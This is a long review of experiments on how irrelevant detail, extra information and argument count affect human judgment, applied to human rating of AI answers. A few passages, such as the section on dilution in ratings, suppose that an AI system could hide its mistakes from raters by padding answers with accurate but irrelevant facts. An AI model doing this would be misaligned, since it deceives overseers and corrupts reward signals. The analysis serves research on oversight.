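Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, tested another remedy, asking for frequencies instead of probabilities, on 108 graduate auditing students, most of them already working as auditors. The students read three warning signs of fraud, estimated how likely fraud was, then read three nondiagnostic facts and estimated again. Some gave a probability and others a frequency, meaning a number of companies out of a larger group. When the added facts were favourable to the company, the probability estimates fell by 25 percentage points on average and the frequency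 estimates by 8. When the facts were neutral, the format made no clear difference.

The first estimates may have been much too high before they fell by 25 points. In an earlier version of the case, without the three warning signs, the correct answer was about 8%. Participants who gave probabilities missed that figure by 54 points on average, so most of them must have guessed far above it. The warning signs would justify a higher figure, but we don't know how much higher. Even so, the favourable facts may have moved some people closer to the right answer for a bad reason.

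### When weak support lowers belief

The facts about Robert's tennis were irrelevant, so in theory they should have had no effect. Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) found that even evidence in favour of a conclusion can make people believe it less. They call this the weak evidence effect.

In one question, Fernbach and colleagues asked how likely the Republicans were to win the House of Representatives in 2010 (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). Some participants first read that a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race had won the endorsement of the state's largest newspaper. In another version, according to The Phoenix's *The ''Weak Evidence Effect''*, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $30 if the Republicans won. On average, the bet is better for anyone who thinks the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. Participants who had read about the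 endorsement were less likely to take the bet. The researchers suggest that people who have just read one weak reason for an outcome neglect stronger reasons they would otherwise have considered.

But lowering one's belief can also be sensible. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks, each 1 to 9 inches long, averaged more or less than 5 inches. A contestant who could see all five showed the judge one of them. Everyone knew that one contestant earned a reward if the judge decided the average was above 5 inches, and the other if the judge decided it was below.

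Suppose the contestant who wants a long average shows a 6-inch stick. The contestant would surely have shown a longer stick if the set had one. If every whole number of inches is equally likely, a set whose longest stick is 6 inches averages only about 3.8. Showing the 6-inch stick is therefore evidence against a long average, even though its length alone would be weak evidence for one.

Barnett and colleagues first asked participants which stick from an example set they would expect a contestant to show, and about two-thirds expected the strongest. When these people later saw weak evidence, their average belief in the contestant's side was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Everyone else averaged 50.1, so the weak evidence had no effect on them. Participants came to the task with these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about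 the game, but it is still hard to call the first group irrational.

### A large replication that failed

Tetlock and Boettger's basic comparison for Robert's GPA involved only 40 people. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the task with 796. Participants predicted a student's GPA from information that pointed to high or low marks, and some also read irrelevant facts, such as that the student described himself as cheerful. The researchers used several sets of facts so that the result wouldn't depend on one choice of wording. They found no dilution. If irrelevant facts cancelled half the effect of study hours, a sample of that size should have revealed it easily.

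*When judging candidate's, less is more* (Seth, 2022), a master's thesis at Lund University, offers a possible reason. In the study, 145 people judged the same 15 job candidates. Adding hobbies, siblings and favourite foods made no difference. But adding personality traits unrelated to performance, along with the candidates' self-descriptions, changed the rankings and made the scores vary more. People may ignore obviously irrelevant facts but be swayed by those that only look relevant. This is one small study, and it doesn't explain why cheerfulness affected predictions in 1989 but not in 2022.

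*The Moral Dilution Effect* (McHugh and Igou, 2025) reports four studies with a total of 2,535 participants. People judged both morally good and morally bad individuals less extremely when the descriptions included irrelevant information. This dilution effect was more robust for bad people. The researchers ruled out one explanation, that ordinary details make a wrongdoer seem more human.

Judgments of moral character may be easier to dilute than judgments of GPA because there is no obvious rule for turning facts about a person's character into a score. The amount of relevant evidence also seems to matter. In two experiments on criminal cases, irrelevant information diluted judgments of guilt only when there was little relevant evidence. When there was more, irrelevant details about the defendant's character changed how people felt about him but not whether they thought he was guilty. Dilution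 is probably real, given the experiments with beads, faces and moral judgments, but the student experiments that made it famous are now weak evidence for it.

### What dilution would do to ratings of AI output

Suppose a rater sees ten short answers, five right and five wrong, and rates each right answer 90% likely to be correct and each wrong one 10%. Adding irrelevant detail to the answers then moves these ratings to 75% and 25%. Average confidence is still 50%, and the rater still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so the AUC stays at 1. But the calibration error rises from 10 to 25 percentage points, and an overseer who rejects every answer rated below 20% now catches none of the wrong answers instead of all five.

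The effect on average confidence depends on how many of the answers are right. The same dilution would raise average confidence from 26% to 35% if eight of the ten answers were wrong, and lower it from 74% to 65% if eight were right. An experimenter who tested mostly wrong answers could therefore see confidence rise and conclude that detail impresses raters, when the details had only made raters less sure that the wrong answers were wrong.

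The dilution effect predicts that padding will lower confidence in good answers, but it may also protect answers that deserve a firm rejection. A rater who knows that Mercury is the closest planet on average should mark down the long Venus answer as severely as the short one, but a page of accurate facts about orbits and probes might make the rater more lenient. Eilifsen and colleagues point out that fraudsters are likely to show auditors favourable information, the kind that lowered fraud estimates most. An AI system that had learned to hide its mistakes could do the same using only true statements in the padding.

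## Experiments on the amount of information, confidence and belief

Irrelevant facts about a student or a defendant often make people less confident in their judgments, while relevant facts usually make them more confident. The added confidence is reasonable if the facts also make people more accurate. Several researchers have tested this by giving people information in stages and comparing their confidence with their accuracy as they received more.

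*Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (Stuart Oskamp, 1965) reports one of the earliest of these experiments. Eight clinical psychologists, 18 graduate students in psychology and six undergraduates read the life history of a real man, called Joseph Kidd in the study, in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about Kidd's behaviour and attitudes, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Every question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20%.

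| What the judges had read so far | Average accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few basic facts about Kidd | 26.0% | 33.2% |
| Plus Kidd's childhood | 23.0% | 39.2% |
| Plus high school and college | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Plus army service and later life | 27.8% | 52.8% |

The judges never did much better than guessing, but their confidence rose by nearly 20 points. They were about 7 points overconfident at the start and 25 at the end. They also changed fewer answers as they read more, about 13 after the second instalment and 8 after the fourth, so they may have been interpreting each new fact to fit the view of Kidd they already had. The questions were very hard, which tends to make people overconfident, but the judges answered the same questions each time, so difficulty doesn't explain why their overconfidence grew.

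In *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to finance researchers, Paul Slovic described his study of eight handicappers, people who predict horse races from the horses' past performance. Each handicapper picked from a list of 88 variables the five they would most want to know, then the best 10, 20 and 40. They then ranked the top five horses in 40 past races, once with each set of variables, without knowing which races or horses they were.

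According to the text of the talk, reprinted in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (2020), the handicappers were on average as accurate with five variables as with 40. With more information, two improved, three got worse and three stayed about the same, but all eight became more confident. Commonly quoted figures put accuracy at about 17% throughout, while confidence rose from 19% to 34%. If those figures are right, the handicappers were almost well calibrated with five variables and badly overconfident with 40.

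Eight people is a small sample, and the later variables unsurprisingly helped less, since the handicappers had picked the most useful ones first. A more telling result is that with more information, they changed their rankings more often when they judged the same race twice. Any benefit from the extra facts may have disappeared because the handicappers combined them less reliably.

The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011) describes a study of college football with similar results. Researchers asked football experts to predict the winners of games between unnamed teams. The experts began with six statistics about each team's season and received six more at a time until they had 30. They picked 63% of winners correctly with six statistics and 67% with all 30, while their average confidence rose from 68% to 79%. The extra information may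 have helped a little, but the gap between their confidence and their accuracy grew from 5 percentage points to 12.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) reports three studies in which confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. The researchers suggest that people don't allow for how hard it is to use the extra information well. The added confidence might be justified for a computer that weighed all 30 statistics properly, but not for a person trying to keep them all in mind. In his blog post, the psychologist Art Markman adds that more facts give people more freedom to pick the ones that fit the story they already prefer. A rater reading an AI answer may not need to pick, because the AI has already selected the facts.

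In all these studies the extra information did little harm to accuracy on average. *The illusion of knowledge* (Hall, Ariss and Todorov, 2007) found a case where it reduced accuracy. Participants predicted professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score, and half of them also got the team names. The names made basketball fans more confident and less accurate. Fans who knew the names paid less attention to the statistics, partly because they liked to bet on familiar teams against the odds. When they bet real money, they earned less than fans who didn't know the names, but still believed the names had helped.

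Familiarity is sometimes a useful guide. In *Effects of ignorance and information on judgments and decisions*, Ayton, Onkal and McReynolds (2011) found that Turkish students who knew very little about English football predicted its matches about as well as English students did. The Turkish students did this by choosing teams or cities they had heard of. Familiarity probably hurt the basketball fans because they had better information to use. An AI answer could mislead a rater in a similar way if its many familiar, accurate details drew attention away from the one or two facts that settle the question.

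### When more information helps

Extra information can also reduce overconfidence. In an experiment published in 1986, people gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing an unknown quantity. Their ranges were too narrow, as usual in such experiments, but less so when they had more information. Their predictions became more accurate and they widened their ranges, perhaps because the additional facts reminded them how much the quantity could vary. Asking raters for a range might therefore give a different result from asking how sure they are, at least for numerical answers.

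In three studies reported in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, people who were more willing to consider other views tended to collect more information before making an estimate, and those who collected more performed better. But they decided when to stop, whereas Oskamp's judges had to read everything they were given, as a rater has to read whatever the AI wrote.

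Experts' confidence is also weakly related to their accuracy. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* (Miller, Spengler and Spengler, 2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found a correlation of 0.15, which means that clinicians were slightly more likely to be right when they were more confident. The link was weakest when they made repeated judgments, as Oskamp's judges did.

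The averages in the staged experiments show worse calibration, but we can't judge discrimination from them. The football experts' confidence, for example, may have risen more on the games they got right.

### Nine arguments or three

The handicappers and football experts received raw figures and drew their own conclusions. An AI answer usually states a conclusion and argues for it, so it is more like the messages in persuasion experiments.

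In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo had undergraduates read an editorial in favour of a campus policy. It contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak. Some students expected the policy to affect them and others didn't. According to an article from the Rotman School of Management, the effect of the six extra arguments depended on both how strong the arguments were and whether the students expected to be affected.

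| | Nine weak arguments, compared with three | Nine strong arguments, compared with three |
|---|---|---|
| The policy won't affect the reader | More persuasive | More persuasive |
| The policy will affect the reader | Less persuasive | More persuasive |

Students with nothing at stake seem to have noticed the large number of arguments without looking closely at them. Students who expected the policy to affect them read more carefully, so each extra weak argument gave them another reason to doubt the policy.

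Counting arguments is a reasonable way to judge a message if it usually works. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) suggests that people learn a rule that "length implies strength" because the strong messages they encounter tend to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones. In the paper's experiment, length mattered more to people who knew little about the topic, while those who knew more paid attention to the quality of the arguments.

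Other researchers have had trouble getting the pattern that Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave students a message with either two or six arguments, from a university administrator who had either praised or insulted undergraduates. In the data from 183 students, those who expected to discuss the topic later were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference to them. Those who expected to discuss something else were more persuaded by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no difference to them. This is almost the opposite of what we would expect if students who didn't expect to discuss the topic simply counted the arguments.

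The two results may differ because readers who don't want to evaluate arguments use whichever shortcut is easiest. Chaiken had given readers a memorable person to like or dislike, and nine arguments are more conspicuous than six. If so, hurried raters won't always favour the answer with the most arguments, because they may notice a friendly tone or neat formatting more easily.

*Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) describes another attempt, again with three or nine arguments. The researchers gave some students a real stake by letting them vote on the questions in their final exam. Neither the number of arguments nor the students' stake had a significant effect, separately or together. The arguments were of moderate quality, so careful readers might have had little reason to change their views in either direction. The researchers also suspected that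 mentioning an exam had made everyone read carefully.

*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) combined the results of many experiments on how people's involvement in an issue affects persuasion. When an issue affected people's own prospects, strong arguments persuaded them more than they persuaded uninvolved people. Weak arguments persuaded them less, but this result was less consistent. These findings moderately support the idea that people are more careful when they have a stake in an issue, but leave some doubt about whether careful raters will reliably give padded output lower ratings.

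Petty and Cacioppo also counted an argument as strong if it made people think favourable thoughts, whether or not it was logically sound, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, add that the strong and weak arguments differed in how desirable their claims were as well as in how convincing they were. The careful students therefore showed that they could reject arguments that sounded weak. A fluent AI can write nine false arguments that sound strong, and nobody tested whether the students could reject arguments like those.

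### Mixing weak arguments with strong ones

An AI answer is more likely to mix good and poor arguments than to contain only one kind. An experiment on the same sort of campus policy separately varied the number of strong and weak arguments. Adding weak arguments to strong ones made the message change people's attitudes less. Participants also listed their thoughts while reading, and the lists suggested that they had combined their favourable and unfavourable reactions into one overall impression, as averaging predicts.

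More recently, *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reported that people who see more arguments think the writer is more of an expert, but also think the writer is trying harder to persuade them. Presenter Notes' *How Every Extra Argument Raises Your Expertise and Their Guard* says that the research consisted of five experiments with more than 3,000 people. The two impressions could cancel out, so an experiment that measured only agreement might find no effect even though readers had reacted strongly to the extra arguments. In other settings, the positive effect seems stronger. McCormick and McElroy's *Healthy choices in context* (2009) found in an experiment on health messages that people intended to do more about their health after reading more arguments.

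Raters may be less suspicious of a chatbot that gives fifteen reasons than of a colleague who does, because they don't imagine that the chatbot wants anything. Suspicion would then do less to offset the impression of expertise. This is only a guess, but researchers could test it by giving people the same list of arguments and attributing it to either an AI or a person.

### Trivial details in testimony

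Detail can also affect whether people believe a witness. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had people act as jurors in two invented cases, one about a car hitting a pedestrian and one about a robbery and murder. In both, witnesses gave conflicting accounts. The amount of detail they gave affected how credible the jurors found them, as well as the jurors' judgments of negligence in the car case and guilt in the murder case.

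Bell and Loftus then tested details that had no bearing on the crime. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 experiment in which a prosecution witness identified the defendant as the culprit and a defence witness said it was someone else. The defence witness mentioned that the culprit had dropped "a few store items" in one version of the testimony, and a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi in the other.

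Mentioning the sweets and the drink made no significant difference by itself, but it made a large difference when the prosecution witness was asked what the items were and couldn't remember. In that version, 47% of the jurors voted guilty if the defence witness had been vague, but only 6% did if she had named the items. The jurors thought that a witness who remembered the Milk Duds must also have a better memory for the culprit's face.

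This effect has not replicated well. Bell reports that in four later studies, small details had no significant effect on how honest people seemed. Jones (1994), in *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses*, varied trivial detail along with the witness's memory and confidence, and found that the detail affected neither judgments of guilt nor ratings of the witness. Jurors did respond to a witness who had both a strong memory and high confidence. Perhaps detail matters mainly when people have no better way to judge a witness's memory, or when another witness's failure to remember draws attention to the detail.

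If so, the effect may be stronger when raters compare two AI answers than when they score one at a time. An answer that gives an exact date and the name of a space probe can make a vaguer answer seem poorly informed, even though raters wouldn't have noticed those details were missing if they had read the vaguer answer alone.

The jurors' reasoning may have been wrong even about human witnesses. Bell cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which witnesses who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately than other witnesses did, probably because people who are studying a face pay less attention to what is around it.

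### When detail costs nothing

Even so, it is often reasonable to trust a detailed account from a person. Describing a scene one witnessed is easier than inventing details and keeping them consistent, and a check could expose the invented ones.

Suppose accurate witnesses give vivid details 60% of the time and inaccurate ones 20% of the time. Vivid details then have a likelihood ratio of 3, and a juror who was 50% sure that a witness was accurate should become 75% sure. If the witness gives no such details, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8, or one half, and the juror should drop to 33%.

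Suppose an AI gives vivid details in 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The ratio is 1, so the details should not affect a rater's confidence. A rater who still uses the rule that worked for witnesses will be 75% sure of detailed answers and 33% sure of plain ones, when the correct confidence is 50% for both.

The ratio for a real AI system won't be exactly 1. A model might give more precise details on topics it usually gets right, which would make detail a weak sign of accuracy. Or it might add more padding when it lacks relevant information, which would make detail a sign of error. The next round of training could change which of these is true.

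Details can become evidence again if somebody checks them. A receipt could expose a witness who invents a can of Diet Pepsi, and a rater could expose an AI that invents a citation by looking it up. Suppose every detail in the AI's right answers is true, but half of its wrong answers contain at least one false detail. A rater who checks all the details in an answer and finds them true should raise their confidence that the answer is right from 50% to 67%. A rater who only sees that the details are there should stay at 50%. Checking the details doesn't help if everything in the wrong answers is true except the conclusion, as in the long Venus answer.

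### Which raters resemble these readers?

Like the students who thought the campus policy wouldn't affect them, a crowd worker comparing two answers to someone else's question has little reason to care which is right. With 100 seconds for the comparison, the worker also has little time to find out. If Petty and Cacioppo's result holds for such workers, they will give some credit to weak arguments merely because there are many of them. Developers can give workers more reason to care by paying for accuracy or auditing the work, which might make them more like the students who thought the policy would affect them.

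According to Petty and Cacioppo's theory, people evaluate arguments only if they are both motivated and able to. A lawyer paid to review AI-written contracts has a stake in the outcome and relevant knowledge, so weak arguments should count against the AI. People who care but can't follow the reasoning may still have to rely on shortcuts such as the number of arguments. An expert overseeing an AI whose work no human can check would be in that position, however conscientious they were.

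Expertise also gives less protection against overconfidence than against weak arguments. Some of Oskamp's judges were practising clinicians, Slovic's handicappers were chosen for their skill, and the football predictions came from people who knew the sport well. All of these groups took the task seriously and used the extra information, but their confidence rose faster than their accuracy. A careful expert might therefore ignore the padding in an AI answer, read all the relevant material and still be too confident in the verdict.

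## Experiments on distracting details and information overload

Someone who reads the long Venus answer might remember the Soviet probe and miss the weak step in the argument about distance. Education researchers have studied a similar problem in lessons since 1989. They test whether students learn less when a lesson includes "seductive details", their term for material that is interesting but irrelevant to what the lesson teaches.

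In a typical experiment, two groups of students read a short lesson, for example on how lightning forms. One group's version also includes anecdotes. Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* gives the example of a lightning strike that killed 16 people at a church in Rwanda in 2018. Both groups then take a recall test on the main points. Often they also take a transfer test, which asks them to apply those points to a new problem, such as why some storm clouds produce no lightning. Neither test covers the anecdotes.

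Tislar and Steelman (2021) tested distracting details with 132 undergraduates and a lesson on plate tectonics. They selected details by how interesting and how important they were, and matched them for word count and reading level. The most interesting details did no consistent harm. They reduced recall only among students who had also received learning objectives, which is odd, because objectives should help students see what to ignore. But each of the six groups had only about 22 students, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

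### How much seductive details reduce learning

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find that seductive details reduce learning. In Sundararajan and Adesope's (2020) analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students in total, those who learned with seductive details did worse on the tests. Australian Catholic University's *Seductive details* describes the harm as medium-sized, both in that analysis and in an earlier one by Rey (2012) that covered 39 experimental effects.

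The 2026 meta-analysis *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* found a smaller average effect of −0.16 standard deviations, the usual unit for how widely scores are spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The analysis combined 177 effects from 50 studies, using a method that allows for results from the same study being related.

On an exam with a standard deviation of 15 marks, an effect of −0.16 would lower the average score by 2.4 marks. A randomly chosen student who had read the plain lesson would outscore a randomly chosen student from the other group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The harm was greatest for comprehension, followed by recall and then transfer.

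The effect varies a lot around this average. Sundararajan and Adesope found that irrelevant material did more harm when it sat next to a useful diagram, when it stayed in view throughout, as a picture on a slide does, and when it was on paper rather than on a screen. Yet *Testing the seductive details effect* (2021) reports that students who read a longer seductive text did better on the transfer test than those who read a shorter one or none.

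The harm can also disappear if students focus on the relevant material. In an experiment with 80 people learning about electrical circuits, seductive details hindered learning, but prompting learners to explain the relevant material to themselves overcame the problem. Knowledge of the subject also helps, though perhaps not by protecting people from distraction. Sundararajan (2018), in *Seductive Details*, gave 169 people lessons with four different amounts of irrelevant material. Those who already knew more about the subject learned more, whatever the amount.

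Most of the lessons lasted only 6 to 12 minutes, so the results are hard to apply to a 55-minute school class. The short duration matters less for people who rate AI answers, since they often spend even less time on each one.

### Why irrelevant details might get in the way

The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Cognitive load theory distinguishes three demands on this capacity. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the subject, extraneous load comes from anything in the lesson that takes effort without helping, and germane load is the effort of building an understanding. The 2026 meta-analysis found that seductive details reduced learning mainly by adding extraneous load, and that the other two kinds of load played no significant part.

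A rater who wonders why the Venus page mentions a 1970 landing would likewise have less attention left for the claim that the planet with the nearest orbit is the nearest planet. The rater may never think about that claim properly, whereas in dilution people notice the important fact but give it too little weight.

However, the students were trying to learn correct material, and nobody asked them to find a mistake in it, so raters might read more suspiciously. If distraction affects raters as much as it affected the students, it will change any one rating only slightly, but small changes across many thousands of ratings could still influence a reward model.

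### When relevant information becomes too much

Relevant facts also take effort to process. Researchers call it information overload when people receive more information than they can process and make worse decisions as a result. Some of the best-known early experiments on it were about shopping.

In *Brand Choice Behavior as a Function of Information Load* (1974), Jacoby and colleagues had 192 housewives choose between brands, and varied both the number of brands and the amount of information about each. They concluded that the results tended to confirm that consumers can use only a limited amount of information effectively. The experiment replicated an earlier one by Jacoby, Speller and Kohn, which Russo reevaluated later that year in *More Information Is Better*. Malhotra, Jain and Lagakos also published a critique in 1982.

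Experiments that vary the number of brands are difficult to interpret because the best brand is harder to find by luck when there are more of them. A shopper who guesses will pick the best of four brands 25% of the time, but the best of 16 about 6% of the time. Suppose 40% of shoppers find the best of four, and 20% find the best of 16. The second group's success rate is half as high, which looks like overload, but it is 3.2 times the rate expected from guessing, compared with 1.6 times for the first group.

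When two AI answers include more detail, a rater has more information about each one but still has only two options. Experiments that add more brands are therefore of little use for understanding rating. Even the claim that too many options put people off choosing, or leave them less satisfied, is poorly supported. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) found an average effect of almost zero across 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*

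### The inverted U

The most common claim about overload is that decisions improve with more information up to a point, then get worse. On a graph this looks like an upside-down U. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, call the curve controversial but "finally confirmed", and trace it to a 1967 book by Schroder, Driver and Streufert.

The curve comes from a 1965 experiment in which Streufert and Schroder had groups play a tactical game about invading an island. They counted how many of each group's decisions built on one another, and this number rose and then fell as the groups received more information. Eppler and Mengis's version of the graph has "decision accuracy" on the vertical axis. The experiment doesn't justify that label, because a group can connect its decisions cleverly and still make bad ones.

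In later experiments that did measure performance, it sometimes followed the inverted U, sometimes fell steadily as information increased, and sometimes didn't change. The results may differ partly because experimenters added different kinds of information. Iselin (1996) argued that relevant facts should help until people can't process any more, while irrelevant ones should hurt performance from the start because people have to filter them out.

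### Predicting bankruptcy

Accounting researchers can measure the quality of decisions more directly, because they often give people financial information about real companies from the past and ask which ones went bankrupt. Casey (1980) found that people made better predictions with financial ratios, balance sheets and income statements than with ratios alone. Adding the notes to the accounts gave people much more to read but did not improve their predictions further.

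Chewning and Harrell (1990) studied how many pieces of information people used when judging a company's financial health. Some participants used fewer when given eight than when given six, and didn't realise it. A rater could similarly believe their verdict was based on a whole page when it depended on only a few lines.

Hwang and Lin (1999), in *Information dimension, information overload and decision quality*, combined 31 experiments on predicting bankruptcy. Predictions could become less accurate after adding either diverse information, such as a new kind of financial ratio, or repeated information, such as the same ratio for another year. An extra paragraph in an AI answer might therefore do harm whether it makes a new point or restates an old one.

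The research doesn't establish how many facts are safe to include. Lin and Hwang (2000), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of task properties on business failure prediction*, note that accuracy ranged from 41% to 93% across studies and depended on the features of the task. Experiments also disagree about whether redundant information, which mostly repeats what people already have, raises or lowers accuracy. Belkaoui (1984) found that it made people more accurate, while Rakoto (2005) found that it made them less accurate.

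A definition based on time may be more useful for rating. Eppler and Mengis describe one from 1990, in which overload begins when processing the information takes more time than is available. By this definition, a rater who has three minutes with the Venus page and wants to check its citations is clearly overloaded, even though the page would be easy to read.

### Seeing how a model works

In the experiments closest to AI oversight, people saw a computer's prediction and, in some cases, the calculation behind it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four such experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance.

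Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with help from a simple statistical model. Some had a model that used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used eight. The researchers showed only half of each group how much each feature added to or subtracted from the predicted price. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and, with one exception, the same predicted price, so only the presentation of the model differed.

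The model priced ordinary apartments fairly well, but it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. To exploit this, the researchers invented a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. A person who noticed the strange layout could correct the price downwards.

In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, people who could see the model's workings corrected this price less than people who couldn't. They did so even though they could see that each bathroom added $350,000, which is the information needed to find the mistake. A second experiment, with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States, had the same result.

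In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Seeing the model's workings made no significant difference to how well they corrected its mistakes, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms while making their own estimates.

The fourth experiment tested whether people were overlooking the layout. Some participants saw a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw it corrected the price more, and seeing the workings no longer made a significant difference. Without the message, people again did worse if they could see the workings.

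| Experiment | What changed | Did visible workings make people worse at correcting the model? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | Typical US prices | Yes |
| 3 | People estimated prices before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | People no longer guessed what the model would predict | Yes |
| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

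The fourth experiment also helps rule out the possibility that the harm came from asking participants to guess the model's prediction before seeing it, as the first two experiments did. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model guessed more accurately than the other groups, so their guess for the odd apartment was probably too high and may have influenced their final estimate. In the fourth experiment, the researchers removed the guessing step, and showing the workings still did harm.

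Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the results to information overload. This fits the effect of the warning, but the workings of the two-feature model were only a few numbers. If the amount of information were the whole problem, the eight-feature model should have made mistakes much harder to catch, but the number of features had no strong effect. It may be more likely that people looked at the calculation instead of the apartment. If so, a short explanation that directs attention to the wrong place could hide an error just as effectively as a long one.

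The amount of information did seem to matter on ordinary apartments. People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model strayed further from its predictions than other groups did, and their own estimates were less accurate. They would have done better to follow the model. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

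The experiments show that a model's visible workings can distract people from an error, but they don't measure how often this happens when people read a chatbot's answer. Neither version of the model gave an argument in words, and the participants were members of the public working on one kind of problem. The visible workings were also relevant and correct, unlike padding.

### Explanations and average accuracy

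A broader set of experiments suggests that explaining an AI's predictions makes little difference to people's accuracy on average. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies in which people chose between options with help from an AI. Across 7,706 participants, explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations compared with predictions alone. In the studies with the lowest risk of bias, the improvement was 0.05 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

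Most of these explanations highlighted the features behind a prediction, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the result. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The explanations are quite unlike a page of prose with citations, but both add detail that people might expect to help them judge an AI's output.

An average effect close to zero can hide a change that matters for oversight. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and people accept 60 of its right answers and 10 of its wrong ones. If they are correct whenever they reject a wrong answer, they get 70 cases right. If explanations then lead them to accept four more right answers and four more wrong ones, they still get 70 cases right, but the false positive rate rises from 50% to 70%. To detect this, experimenters would have to report results separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

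### Errors can increase when confidence doesn't

Few of these studies measured confidence, and those that did rarely found that extra information raised it. In the first apartment experiment, people who could see the workings of the two-feature model were slightly more confident in its predictions than people who had the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. The difference was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and the first group did not follow their model more closely. The second, almost identical experiment found no significant difference in confidence.

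Most accounting experiments that measured confidence also found that more information did not change it. People may not notice when they have too much information. Hirsch and Volnhals (2012) found that people felt more overloaded with the ideal amount of information than with too little, but not significantly more with too much than with the ideal amount.

Oskamp's judges and Slovic's handicappers, by contrast, became more confident as they received more information. They knew that they had more than before, whereas each participant in the apartment experiments saw only one version of the model. A rater who compares a long answer with a short one can also see which contains more, so the rater's confidence might rise too.

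The experiments on distraction and overload are stronger evidence that detail hides errors than that it increases trust. But a rater can become overconfident without feeling more confident. For example, a rater who is 70% confident in their verdicts and gets 70% of them right is well calibrated. If extra detail lowers their accuracy to 60% and their confidence stays the same, they become 10 points overconfident.

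## Experiments in which people judge AI answers of different length and sourcing

Researchers have also tested how people respond to detail in AI-written text. In an early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow, a programming help site. The participants overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answers in about two-thirds of the comparisons, but 77% of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer were wrong.

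The researchers blamed the comprehensive, well-written style of ChatGPT's answers. However, the AI and human answers differed in tone and layout as well as detail, and the 77% depends partly on how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong overall.

### Longer explanations for the same answers

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length on its own, using three AI models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers had each model present its answers in nine ways, combining three lengths with three levels of stated certainty. The shortest version was one sentence saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the answer. The middle version added a brief reason, and the longest explained the answer with no length limit. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 9, 34 and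 115 words. The longest version had a median of 64 words for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini.

Sixty people judged answers from each of two models, and 59 judged answers from the third. Each person saw 40 questions, each with one version of the answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Different people saw different versions of the same answer, so the long explanations didn't come with better answers than the short ones.

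Participants were more confident in answers with a short explanation than in answers with none, and more confident still when the explanation was long. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affect confidence differently as if they affect it equally. The Bayes factor for short explanations compared with none was over 100.

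The extra explanation did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where guessing would give 0.5. The Bayes factor for this comparison was 0.23, so the data fit the hypothesis of no difference about four times as well as the alternative.

Both AUCs are slightly below the 0.59 to 0.60 that 122 other people achieved with the models' ordinary explanations. The experiment's design may explain the difference. Each answer appeared with all three levels of certainty, whether it was right or wrong, so anyone who relied on the stated certainty was relying on a cue unrelated to correctness.

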